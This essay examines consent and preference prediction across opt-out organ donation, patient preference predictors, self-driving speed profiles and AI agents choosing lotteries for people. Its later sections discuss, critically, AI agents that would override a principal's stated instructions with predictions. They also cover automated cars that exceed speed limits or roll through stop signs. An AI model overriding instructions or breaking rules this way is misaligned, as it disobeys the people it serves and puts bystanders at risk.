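Refusals are almost eight times as common in the Netherlands as in England. The English figures include children, to whom deemed consent doesn't apply, and the two populations may hold different views, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large. So many of the English people who have recorded nothing would probably refuse if asked. McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, report that the public still doesn't understand deemed consent.

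Inertia is another reason to doubt that silence means consent. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who started as donors were more likely to remain donors than others were to sign up. If the starting point affects the outcome this much, keeping it is weak evidence of what a person wants.

Bereaved relatives also seem to give silence little weight. Dutch families generally support donation when the dead person had registered a "yes". In both countries, fewer than half of families agree to donation when the only basis is deemed consent or "no objection".

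### Whether the laws increase donation

Before England adopted an opt-out law, some people expected it to save 700 lives a year, according to *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time. They concluded that rates of consent, donation and transplantation are higher under presumed consent, but that it is one factor among many. Countries that adopt such laws often improve their transplant services too, which makes the effect of the law hard to isolate.

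More recent studies of countries that switched to an opt-out system are less encouraging. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) examined Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales and found no increase. The Medical Republic's *Opt-out organ donation isn't enough to boost supply* reports that donation fell by 2.6 per cent, if it changed at all, and that the researchers had to exclude more than 30 other opt-out countries for lack of reliable data. *Crowding out effects of opt out defaults* finds that the average rise in countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 was too small to be statistically significant.

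Jansen and colleagues compared 2017–2019 with 2022–2025 in England and the Netherlands, leaving out the worst of the pandemic. The share of potential donors for whom doctors obtained consent fell from about 37 to 36 per cent in England. It rose from about 34 to 36 per cent in the Netherlands, a difference that could be due to chance. English donor numbers fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,043 in 2020 and had risen only to 1,207 by 2025.

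The share of Dutch families who agreed when doctors approached them rose from 48 per cent in 2020 to 56 per cent in 2025. But doctors had stopped approaching many families of people who had registered a "no", so the remaining families were already more favourable to donation. The number of Dutch donors reached a record 360 in 2024, partly because more people donated after euthanasia and methods of preserving organs improved.

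A large benefit from the English law alone now looks unlikely. But this evidence doesn't prove that the law reduced donation, because the pandemic also disrupted hospitals and public opinion of the National Health Service worsened sharply after 2020. A British working group has advised staff to talk with grieving families about what the dead person valued and not to bring up the law, because mentioning it may provoke resistance.

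### Predicting what a patient would choose

An unconscious patient can't consent by raising an arm or filling in a form. In many countries, a relative must then use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer.

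Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites the usual estimate of their accuracy, about 68 per cent, from a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would first survey many people about their age, religion, education, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A model would then compare an incapacitated patient with the people surveyed. If 75 out of 100 similar people would refuse a ventilator, the model would estimate a 75 per cent chance that the patient would refuse one.

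Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a typical member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version they called the P4. They would take a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and train it further on material about the individual patient, such as her emails, medical records and questionnaire answers.

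Nobody had completed and formally tested a full P4 by April 2026, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The closest work came from a team that included two critics of the P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, and used other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did.

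Most tests of language models have been about other kinds of choice. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, then asked the models to answer a social survey as each person would.

| Who or what made the prediction | What they predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and other surrogates | Treatment choices | About 68% correct |
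| Swiss machine-learning models | Whether a person wants resuscitation | Up to 70.6% correct |
| Language models given interviews | Answers to a social survey | 85% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers |
| Language-model "digital twins" | Choices in an experiment on how options are presented | Under 60% correct |

Accuracy of about 85 per cent in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve, as Earp and colleagues suggest, but the interview study measured accuracy relative to how often people repeated their own answers after two weeks. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, a model that reached 85 per cent of that rate would match 68 per cent of their answers, which is no better than surrogates do.

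The other percentages also need to be compared with a baseline. If 70 per cent of people want resuscitation, a doctor who assumes that everyone does will be right 70 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the patient. A predictor is most useful for people whose wishes are unusual, but language models may predict those wishes poorly. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared simulated answers about trust in the health system with real people's, and found that the simulated ones clustered around the middle.

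Models are improving quickly, and someone may soon build a P4 that clearly beats relatives. Several of the objections would still apply to it.

### Reasons, records and group statistics

Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient requires understanding her personal reasons, which relatives learn by sharing her life. Earp and colleagues answered that it helps to know a grandfather wouldn't want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows why. They added that relatives predict patients' choices poorly, which suggests they seldom understand a patient's reasons well enough to do so. A P4 could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father after a stroke. His family could read the email and judge whether he meant it. That would be an advantage over seeing only a percentage, though the prediction might not have been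 based on the email.

Another objection is that the records capture conduct, not decisions about treatment. People post what they want others to see, and may never have thought about ventilators when they wrote to friends. Earp and colleagues accept this about social media and would let people choose which data to include. They also point out that people may give socially acceptable answers when they discuss future care with a doctor. But those people at least know they are answering a question about their treatment.

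Past decisions can also go out of date. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways nobody could predict. Such changes can make a relative's judgement or a written instruction wrong, as well as a predictor's output.

The complaint about group statistics applies most directly to Rid and Wendler's version. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the objection that a patient's own values should guide her treatment, not correlations with her race, age or income. Those correlations can also have troubling causes. Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than white Americans to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of a history of mistrust. A model trained on such records could count distrust of doctors as a wish for every possible treatment.

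Personal data would reduce this problem but might not remove it. Starke and Jox warn that a language model could fall back on the majority views in its original training text. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that developers can test and adjust for.

Others would rather help people write down their wishes while they can. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors have encouraged this for decades with limited success, and that many patients have neither instructions nor a suitable relative. They would keep relatives and doctors responsible for the decision rather than let the P4 decide alone.

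### When the person can answer

These replies are persuasive when the patient is unconscious, because the predictor is being compared with whatever else is available. Earp and colleagues make that comparison repeatedly, and say that the uncertainty comes from the patient's incapacity, whichever method doctors use. But an AI agent's principal can usually read and answer a message. Suppose a predictor is right 85 times out of 100, and a person who can answer always states her wishes correctly.

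| | Unconscious patient | Principal who can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the predictor | A relative, right 68 times in 100 | Asking her, right 100 times in 100 |
| Effect of using the predictor instead | 17 fewer mistakes | 15 more mistakes |

Asking is less reliable than the table assumes, because people sometimes give inconsistent answers. But a principal who says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday has changed her mind, as she is entitled to, and an agent that still relied on Monday's answer would be acting against her instructions.

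Even a perfect predictor would give the agent only information. A surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient will agree to an operation must still ask him, because he has not yet given her permission. If he refuses, she must not operate.

Earp and colleagues think a P4 should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, which may not be the one she would have chosen. Their example is a patient whose fear of needles would have made her refuse a drip. Once she is unconscious, they think doctors should not withhold the drip just because of that fear. But while she is awake and competent, her refusal settles the matter, even if she refuses out of fear and later regrets it. An agent that used the same method on a principal who could answer would override her choice based on its prediction of what fits her values.

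An agent may occasionally be unable to reach its principal when a decision can't wait. The principal's situation is then closer to the patient's. A prediction of what she would agree to may be the best guide available, within the limits Feinberg set on relying on someone's disposition to agree.

Prediction can also help people who are able to answer. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using a P4 to draft a person's instructions for future care, which she could correct and approve while still competent. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train a prototype agent to represent them in such decisions, and studied how they coped and which features they wanted. An agent planning a ski tour could likewise propose the route it expects its principal to prefer and state the risk. She could then give permission by approving the route, or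 change it and so show that the prediction was wrong before anyone acts on it.

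## Cars that drive on their owner's behalf

An automated car could predict its owner's wishes from an unusually good record, because she shows how she likes to drive whenever she takes the wheel. Engineers have often assumed that she wants the car to drive the same way. If she follows other cars closely and corners fast, she has apparently accepted the risks, and the car would only be taking them for her. The inference is stronger here than with skiing and shares, because the activity stays the same and only the driver changes.

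### Riding in a copy of one's own driving

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested the assumption on 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route with everyday situations such as slow traffic and left turns. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through four test situations in four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own. Nobody told them that one of the cars copied their driving. To disguise it, the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out wobbles from the simulator's steering.

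The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, though most of them didn't realise this. Depending on the situation, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent had misidentified it. Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

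The evidence is thin. The overall difference was statistically significant, but only two of the four situations showed a significant difference on their own. The test also treated each student's four preferences as separate pieces of evidence, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 15 people can justify. Six students apparently liked their own style best throughout. In one situation, several students had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car, and the average preference was for a bolder style than theirs. One of them, while riding in a copy of their own drive, said that it left more room than they would have.

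*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a later simulator study, supports part of the finding. It examined how a car positions itself in its lane. Participants again failed to recognise their own style, and generally rated it significantly lower than a passive one. But the paper also cites strong evidence that people's preferences for automated driving correlate with how they drive themselves.

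These findings are compatible. Suppose one driver usually does 80 miles an hour on the motorway and would like her car to do 72, while another does 68 and would like 65. The faster driver wants the faster car, so her driving record helps predict her preference, but a car that copied either driver would go faster than that driver would like.

Similarity in personality may also matter. The University of Michigan describes a study of cars with simulated personalities, in which riders felt least safe when they were highly agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable but the car was less so. The researchers recommended giving cars more of these traits rather than matching each car to its rider.

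Basu and colleagues link their result to an older experiment in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. Lack of control also made risks such as nuclear power less acceptable. A passenger can't brake when she feels uneasy, so she may reasonably want a larger safety margin than she leaves when she drives. If people become less willing to take a risk when only the driver changes, an agent has even less reason to expect the same willingness in a different activity.

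### How safe is safe enough

Surveys have asked how much safer than human drivers automated cars would have to be. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) used a sample of 499 people from the Chinese city of Tianjin. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), respondents saw scenarios that gave the number of deaths per kilometre or per head of population, and chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept".

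Liu and colleagues then modelled the share of people who accepted a risk as a function of the logarithm of that risk, so each halving of the risk adds the same number of percentage points to the acceptance rate. With one curve for human drivers and another for automated cars, a researcher can find the level of risk from each that the same share of people would accept. For example, if half would accept 90 deaths caused by human drivers but only 20 caused by automated cars, the automated cars must be four and a half times as safe to be equally acceptable.

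Survey respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. ASIS International applies this ratio to a worldwide rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people, or 174 micromorts per person per year. An acceptable automated system would have to reduce that to about 35 to 44. Later surveys in China and South Korea found the same ratio, and lower trust in the machines seemed to explain it better than negative feelings about them.

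People may not insist on the same standard of safety when buying a car as they do in a survey. But a car twice as safe as a human driver would fail the survey standard, so someone who applied it strictly would keep running a risk of 174 micromorts a year rather than accept a risk of 87.

### When a safety device can kill

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff found a similar pattern in 2003 and called it betrayal aversion. People react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes the harm it should prevent. In one experiment, participants were told the chance that a driver would die in a serious accident and chose between two cars with different airbags.

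| | Killed by the crash | Killed by the airbag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag A | 2% | – | 2% |
| Airbag B | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Most chose airbag A, although it nearly doubled their chance of dying. Most people chose the lower total risk when the extra 0.01 per cent did not come from the device, so those who chose A had not simply misread the numbers.

The size of the effect makes it hard to treat as an ordinary preference. Suppose a person counts a death caused by the airbag as *k* times as bad as one caused by the crash. She prefers airbag A only if

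2 > 1 + 0.01 × *k*,

so *k* must be more than 100. Few people would say, on reflection, that one of these deaths is a hundred times worse than the other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treated the choice as a moral rule of thumb misfiring. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, accepted that people often use such rules but defended this one.

Experiments with money suggest that the aversion is more than confusion about devices. In 2008, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people were generally less willing to take a gamble when the outcome depended on another player's trustworthiness than when it depended on chance, even with identical odds and payoffs. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* kept the probability of betrayal fixed and varied whether players could find out about it. Being able to find out had a substantial effect, so part of what people avoid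 is learning that someone has let them down.

The aversion may also be useful. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found that groups with betrayal-averse members achieved more reciprocity and more profitable exchanges than groups without them. Buyers who refuse airbags that sometimes kill may similarly push manufacturers to make better ones. But the person who chooses airbag A bears the extra risk alone for a benefit that all buyers share.

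An agent can't tell from a refusal alone whether its principal has made an error. If she turns down an automated car because she thinks it crashes more often than she does, the agent can show her the figures, as it would tell a Freetown traveller that the ferry was not the safest boat. If she still refuses, the agent should accept that, because the decision mainly concerns her own safety and she may have good reason to doubt the figures. Tesla claims that its software is far safer than human driving, but a June letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026) called the supporting analysis weak and misleading. Someone who suspects that a manufacturer exaggerates safety fourfold would be sensible to demand a car that is more than four times as safe by the manufacturer's figures.

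The case for discounting the reaction is stronger when the agent can't ask its principal. If it had to choose an airbag for her then, it should probably choose B, because B would give her a better chance of surviving and she probably wouldn't defend a weight of 100 if someone explained it to her.

Discounting betrayal aversion would be much harder to justify when the agent itself adds the risk. Its principal relies on it to look after her interests, so she may mind a micromort from its choice of route much more than one from her own choice. Even if that is irrational, it affects what she would agree to.

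### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. In October 2020, Tesla gave a limited group of users a "rolling stop" function. At junctions where every road has a stop sign, the car could drive through at up to 5.6 miles an hour without stopping, as many human drivers do.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, lists seven conditions for the function to operate. The owner had to enable it in the FSD profile settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles an hour. Visibility had to be good, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of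 30 miles an hour or less.

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Musk had a point, since the conditions ruled out most obvious dangers. But they relied on the car detecting anyone there, and a full stop also protects people whom a driver or a camera has missed. The recall report listed all of these vehicles as having the defect, even though the function worked only for owners who had enabled it. An owner's consent therefore made no difference to whether her car had the defect.

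### From a chosen speed to an inferred one

Until October 2025, owners could tell FSD how far above the speed limit to drive. Version 14 replaced that number with speed profiles. The release notes, which *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025) reproduces, explained that a more assertive profile meant a higher maximum speed. Tesla added the fastest profile, Mad Max, later that month. Its manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five:

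| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

The manual's descriptions of the profiles give no maximum speeds and no estimates of added risk. An owner who moves from Standard to Hurry is agreeing to something less definite than she did with the old setting, when she at least knew how many miles an hour over the limit she was allowing. Like the snowmobile guide's client in Lapland, she knows the next mode is faster, but she has no guide riding ahead to limit the car's speed.

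A writer for Electrek (2026) found the Sloth and Chill settings too slow and kept the car in Standard, because that was usually closest to the speed he wanted. He missed being able to tell the car how far over the speed limit he was comfortable going.

Tesla does not plan to restore the maximum speed setting. In August 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called such a setting an "anti pattern" (a bad design habit) and wrote that the company was working on "better learning of user’s implied preferences". Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* reports that owners were confused, and that some thought Tesla should accept liability for speeding tickets if it chose the speed.

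The best argument for Elluswamy's approach is that a fixed number suits some roads and not others. Basu and colleagues also found that preferences changed with the situation. But their experiment suggests that software that learned from how owners drive would often choose a bolder style than they want as passengers. It would do better to learn from when an owner brakes or selects a slower profile, because these actions show what she dislikes while the car is driving. Even then, an owner who doesn't intervene may not have noticed the speed. Owners should still be able to state a preference, even if the software also learns from what they do.

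### What regulators have said about the faster profiles

Soon after Tesla's Mad Max mode appeared, drivers reported that cars using it exceeded the speed limit. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* cites observations of FSD driving at least 15 miles an hour over the limit and ignoring stop signs. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025), added that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

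Jalopnik's headline overstates this step. NHTSA had already opened its formal investigation of FSD's traffic violations on 7 October, before Mad Max's release. The *ODI Resume* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. In December the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It defines the alleged defect in terms of signals, signs and lane markings, and doesn't mention speeding or the profiles.

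Speeding also came up in a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the agency began evaluating the petition on 9 October 2026. It covers about 1,000 vehicles and four reported incidents, none of them a crash. Because the automated system drives these cars, the agency could not give its usual answer that a supervising owner is responsible.

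European regulators have objected more directly. Tesla doesn't offer the five profiles in Europe. Claims Journal (2026) describes two other settings: "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts to the flow of traffic, and "Speed Offset", which allows speeds above the legal limit. Five days after the Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026, a Swedish official wrote that he was "quite surprised" to learn that the software could speed, according to emails that Electrek describes.

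Sweden's Transport Administration then urged the EU to reject the software unless Tesla disabled Speed Offset. It objected to letting automated systems "systematically exceed" legal limits (newmobility.news, *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues*, 2026). Estonia shared this concern but approved FSD because drivers remain responsible, Just Auto reports. Lithuania, Denmark and Belgium had also approved it by late June, when an EU committee was due to discuss extending the Dutch approval to the whole EU.

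### The people outside the car

The American and Estonian answers determine who must pay a fine or is responsible for a crash, but they don't show that anyone outside the car has accepted the risk. An owner can accept the risk her car poses to her, but she can't accept it on behalf of a cyclist.

The owner's preferences can't reveal what the cyclist would accept, either. Suppose Hurry saves the owner two minutes on a trip, worth $1 to her, and everyone values a micromort at $10, in line with the median American estimate based on wages. The other figures are invented.

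| | Owner | Everyone outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | $1.00 | $0 |
| Added risk | 0.02 micromorts, costing $0.20 | 0.1 micromorts in total, costing $1.00 |
| Net effect | Gains $0.80 | Lose $1.00 |

An agent that had learned the owner's preferences perfectly would choose Hurry, even if the risk to other people were ten times as high. Counting their losses would improve the calculation. But if Hurry saved the owner four minutes instead of two, the total would be positive, and people outside the car would still bear a risk for her benefit without having agreed to it.

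Drivers endanger other people every day without asking them. They couldn't get permission from everyone on a street, and most people who face these risks also benefit from motor traffic. Speed limits and stop signs are the public rules under which drivers may impose these risks. They apply equally to all owners, so an owner's taste for speed doesn't justify a higher limit.

The strongest argument for exceeding the speed limit is that matching the surrounding traffic could reduce the risk to everyone. The Electrek writer observed that nobody wants a car doing exactly 50 while the traffic around it does 60, and a car much slower than the rest may cause dangerous overtaking. This argument might justify something like Contextual Max Speed, but it can't justify Speed Offset or a choice between Hurry and Mad Max, because the speed of the surrounding traffic doesn't depend on the owner's preference.

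Unlike cyclists, passengers can tell the owner how much risk they accept. A friend in the back seat can see the road, object to the speed and request a gentler profile, or get out at the next stop. Accepting the lift is some evidence that she trusts the owner's driving, but little evidence that she accepts the Mad Max profile if she has never heard of it.

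## AI agents that choose gambles for a person

People can misjudge the risks they take, as travellers to Freetown did with the ferry and drivers did with their own driving. A lottery with stated odds and prizes largely avoids this problem, because both the person and her agent know what she is choosing. Ellis and Huang (2026) used lotteries in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to test whether an AI agent learns more about a person's risk attitude from her choices or from her written instructions.

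The researchers recruited American adults online between February and April 2026. Each participant first chose between two lotteries 13 times. Participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and they could refer to their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agent's predictions.

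For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents running Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's language model. They gave one agent only her first 13 choices and the other only her written instructions. Her bonus came from one lottery, which either she or an agent had chosen, so she had a reason to choose and write carefully. People earned $12 on average, including a fixed $5. Ellis and Huang analyzed data from 267 people, after excluding six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

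| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her choices | 74% |

An agent that knew nothing about a person correctly predicted about 8.5 of her 13 choices between lotteries, on average. An agent given her instructions predicted 9.2, and one given her past choices predicted 9.6. In two of the 13 questions, one lottery was plainly better, and the two informed agents predicted nearly all of those answers. On the other 11, the agent given past choices was right about 70 per cent of the time, and the agent given instructions about 66 per cent. A conventional economic model that estimated each person's risk aversion from the same past choices did as well as the language model.

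Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions, provided they came from the harder questions. Cautious and bold people answer the easy questions the same way, so little can be learned from those answers.

### Why written instructions did worse

People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, the agent following them did almost as well as one that saw the choices directly. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as people's own, and used "expected" and "value" much more often. People more often wrote "highest" and "chance".

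Ellis and Huang also found a smaller gap between the two agents when a person's instructions resembled Claude's. The evidence is weak because the resemblance explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the gap.

Past choices helped most with people whose preferences are hard to summarise. Suppose someone can have $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $40. She is then offered a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $40, which divides each of the original chances by four. The experiment used these odds, but the prizes here are invented. Someone who maximises expected utility, weighting the value of each prize by its probability, would choose the $30 both times or the $40 both times. Many people instead take the certain $30 and then try for the $40, a pattern related to a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

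The first 13 choices gave each person four opportunities to show a reversal of this kind. A quarter of people showed none, and for them the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with past choices. Someone who takes a smaller prize when it is certain, but otherwise goes for the bigger one, can include this in her instructions only if she has noticed it.

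The agent that used past choices did better for 46 per cent of people, the agent that used instructions did better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Each person had to pick one of the agents to decide for them. Among those for whom one agent was better, only 56 per cent picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, so the mistake was in their expectations.

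Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar results. GPT's own summaries of people's choices were no more useful than the instructions people had written, but GPT was right 74 per cent of the time when it was given Claude's summaries.

The models differed more when an agent had both a person's written instructions and her past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude then followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT 49 per cent. For Claude, such conflicts arose in a quarter of cases. Because there were only two lotteries, one source had to be right in each conflict, so the three-point overall advantage of past choices means that they were right in about 56 per cent of conflicts. An agent that overrode a person's instructions whenever they conflicted with her past choices would therefore disobey her for little gain in accuracy.

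### What a 74 per cent match leaves open

An agent that matches a person's choice 74 per cent of the time gets three or four choices in 13 wrong. Some of these misses may occur because people would answer the same question differently on another day. The match rate also counts every miss equally, whether the two lotteries were almost equally good or one was much better.

The agents predicted choices between lotteries from other such choices, with small bonuses at stake. Those choices are much more alike than skiing and investing in shares, where a person's willingness to take risks carries over only partly from one to the other.

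The people in the experiment also knew before their first choice that their decisions would instruct an agent. They had agreed to let the agent help with a limited set of similar lotteries, and they could lose no more than a bonus. Someone whose agent reads through her old trades has not agreed to any such arrangement. Knowing that they were teaching an agent may also have made people choose more consistently than they otherwise would have, so ordinary records could be less informative.

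### A proxy or a tool

Even if an agent can predict its user's risk attitude very accurately, it may not be right to copy it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two kinds of agent. A proxy represents its user and tries to take the risks she would take. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the risk attitude and the user picks the tool that suits her, much as employees pick a cautious or an aggressive pension fund.

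A developer could offer several travel assistants, from very cautious to risk-neutral, and publish how many flights each one misses and how long its users wait at airports. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour such tools, partly because a developer can leave out reckless options. They also doubt that anyone can measure an individual's risk attitude precisely enough to build a good proxy.

Much of that doubt concerns lottery questions. People are usually more cautious when the money is real than when it is imaginary. Different methods of asking can even give different answers about which of two people is more cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues found better evidence in a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and others, which asked people how willing they were to take risks. The answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real money, and so did facts such as traffic offences and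 smoking. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that general self-reports and track records are more reliable than choices between lotteries.

Ellis and Huang's result seems to contradict this, since lottery choices predicted better than what people wrote about themselves. But the lotteries paid real money, which removes one of the objections, and the agents only had to predict more lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect a record to be most useful when the new decision is the same kind. The written instructions were also quite different from Dohmen's question, which asks for a number from 0 to 10 and doesn't require anyone to devise a rule. A better test would give one agent that number, another a set of lottery choices and a third a record of past trips, then see which agent best predicted how early the person wanted to leave for the airport.

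Clatterbuck and colleagues warned that written instructions to an agent fail when the user doesn't know her own risk attitude or can't describe it, and many of Ellis and Huang's participants seem to have had that difficulty. The experiment also gives some support to off-the-shelf tools. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65 per cent of the time, and 13 choices' worth of information about the person improved that score by only about one lottery in 13.

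Tools also let a user agree to a level of risk, which is an advantage even over a proxy that predicts it accurately. A user who picks the cautious travel assistant after reading that it misses one flight in 200 has agreed to that risk, whereas a proxy that infers the same level from her past trips has only predicted that she would agree. But her agreement covers only the decisions the menu described, so it would not let the assistant book her a helicopter.

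Asking for approval at the last moment would not solve the proxy's problem. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a user genuinely endorses a plan only if she has had the time and information to consider it, and that developers may be tempted to seek last-minute approval to avoid liability.

### When the principal's attitude is unknown

A new user has no record, and an agent may have to act before she can answer a question. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we choose for another person, we should use that person's risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a driver finds that the back seat belts in her car are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but she doesn't need it to repair the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to skip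 the repair.

Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, sets this proposal among three views of how to choose for someone else:

- The chooser may use any reasonable risk attitude, including her own.
- She must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality.
- She must defer to the other person's attitude.

Thoma's example is a choice between two treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years, and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral doctor would choose it, while a cautious patient might prefer the certain loss of two years.

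Suppose the doctor gambles on a cautious patient's behalf and she loses nothing. For Thoma, whether she has a complaint depends on what a risk attitude is. If it is only a way of getting what she wants, the doctor used a different way and it worked. If she also cares about the chances themselves, he exposed her to something she disliked, even though it turned out well. Thoma thinks the case for deferring to the patient's attitude is clear only on the second view. On either view, a doctor who could have asked the patient should have. Thoma adds that a cautious person might be happy for someone acting for her to take more risk. On average, though, the students in the driving simulator wanted more caution.

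Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's default reflects the harm of a loss but not the harm of a missed gain. A client whose adviser is too cautious loses a chance at money she wanted. Treating that as less serious than losing money she already has is itself a risk-averse judgement.

The portfolio model from the robo-adviser example suggests that taking too little risk can be a better mistake than taking too much, even when missed gains count in full. With the same return and volatility as before, a bold client, with risk aversion of 1.25, does best with all her money in shares, and a cautious one, with risk aversion of 5, does best with a quarter. For each client and portfolio, the table gives the certain extra return that the client would find equally good.

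| | All in shares | A quarter in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Bold client | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Cautious client | −5.0% | 0.6% |

Treating the bold client as cautious costs her 1.4 per cent a year, and the opposite mistake costs the cautious client 5.6 per cent. If the adviser could offer only these two portfolios, the cautious one would be better on average as long as more than one client in five was cautious. With fewer cautious clients than that, Buchak's rule would cost the bold clients more than it saved the others. An adviser that knows what share of its clients are cautious should take that into account.

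Caution can also be the wrong default for someone in trouble. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a riskier option for another person even if it is worse on average, and that this is easier to justify when that person is vulnerable and has only bad options. Suppose a tenant will lose her flat unless she has $1,000 tomorrow. An agent can get her $600 for certain or a 50% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $500 on average, but it is her only chance of keeping the flat.

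An agent must also decide which loss to be cautious about. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a car that drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its passenger hates being late. The car reduces her risk of being late by endangering everyone.

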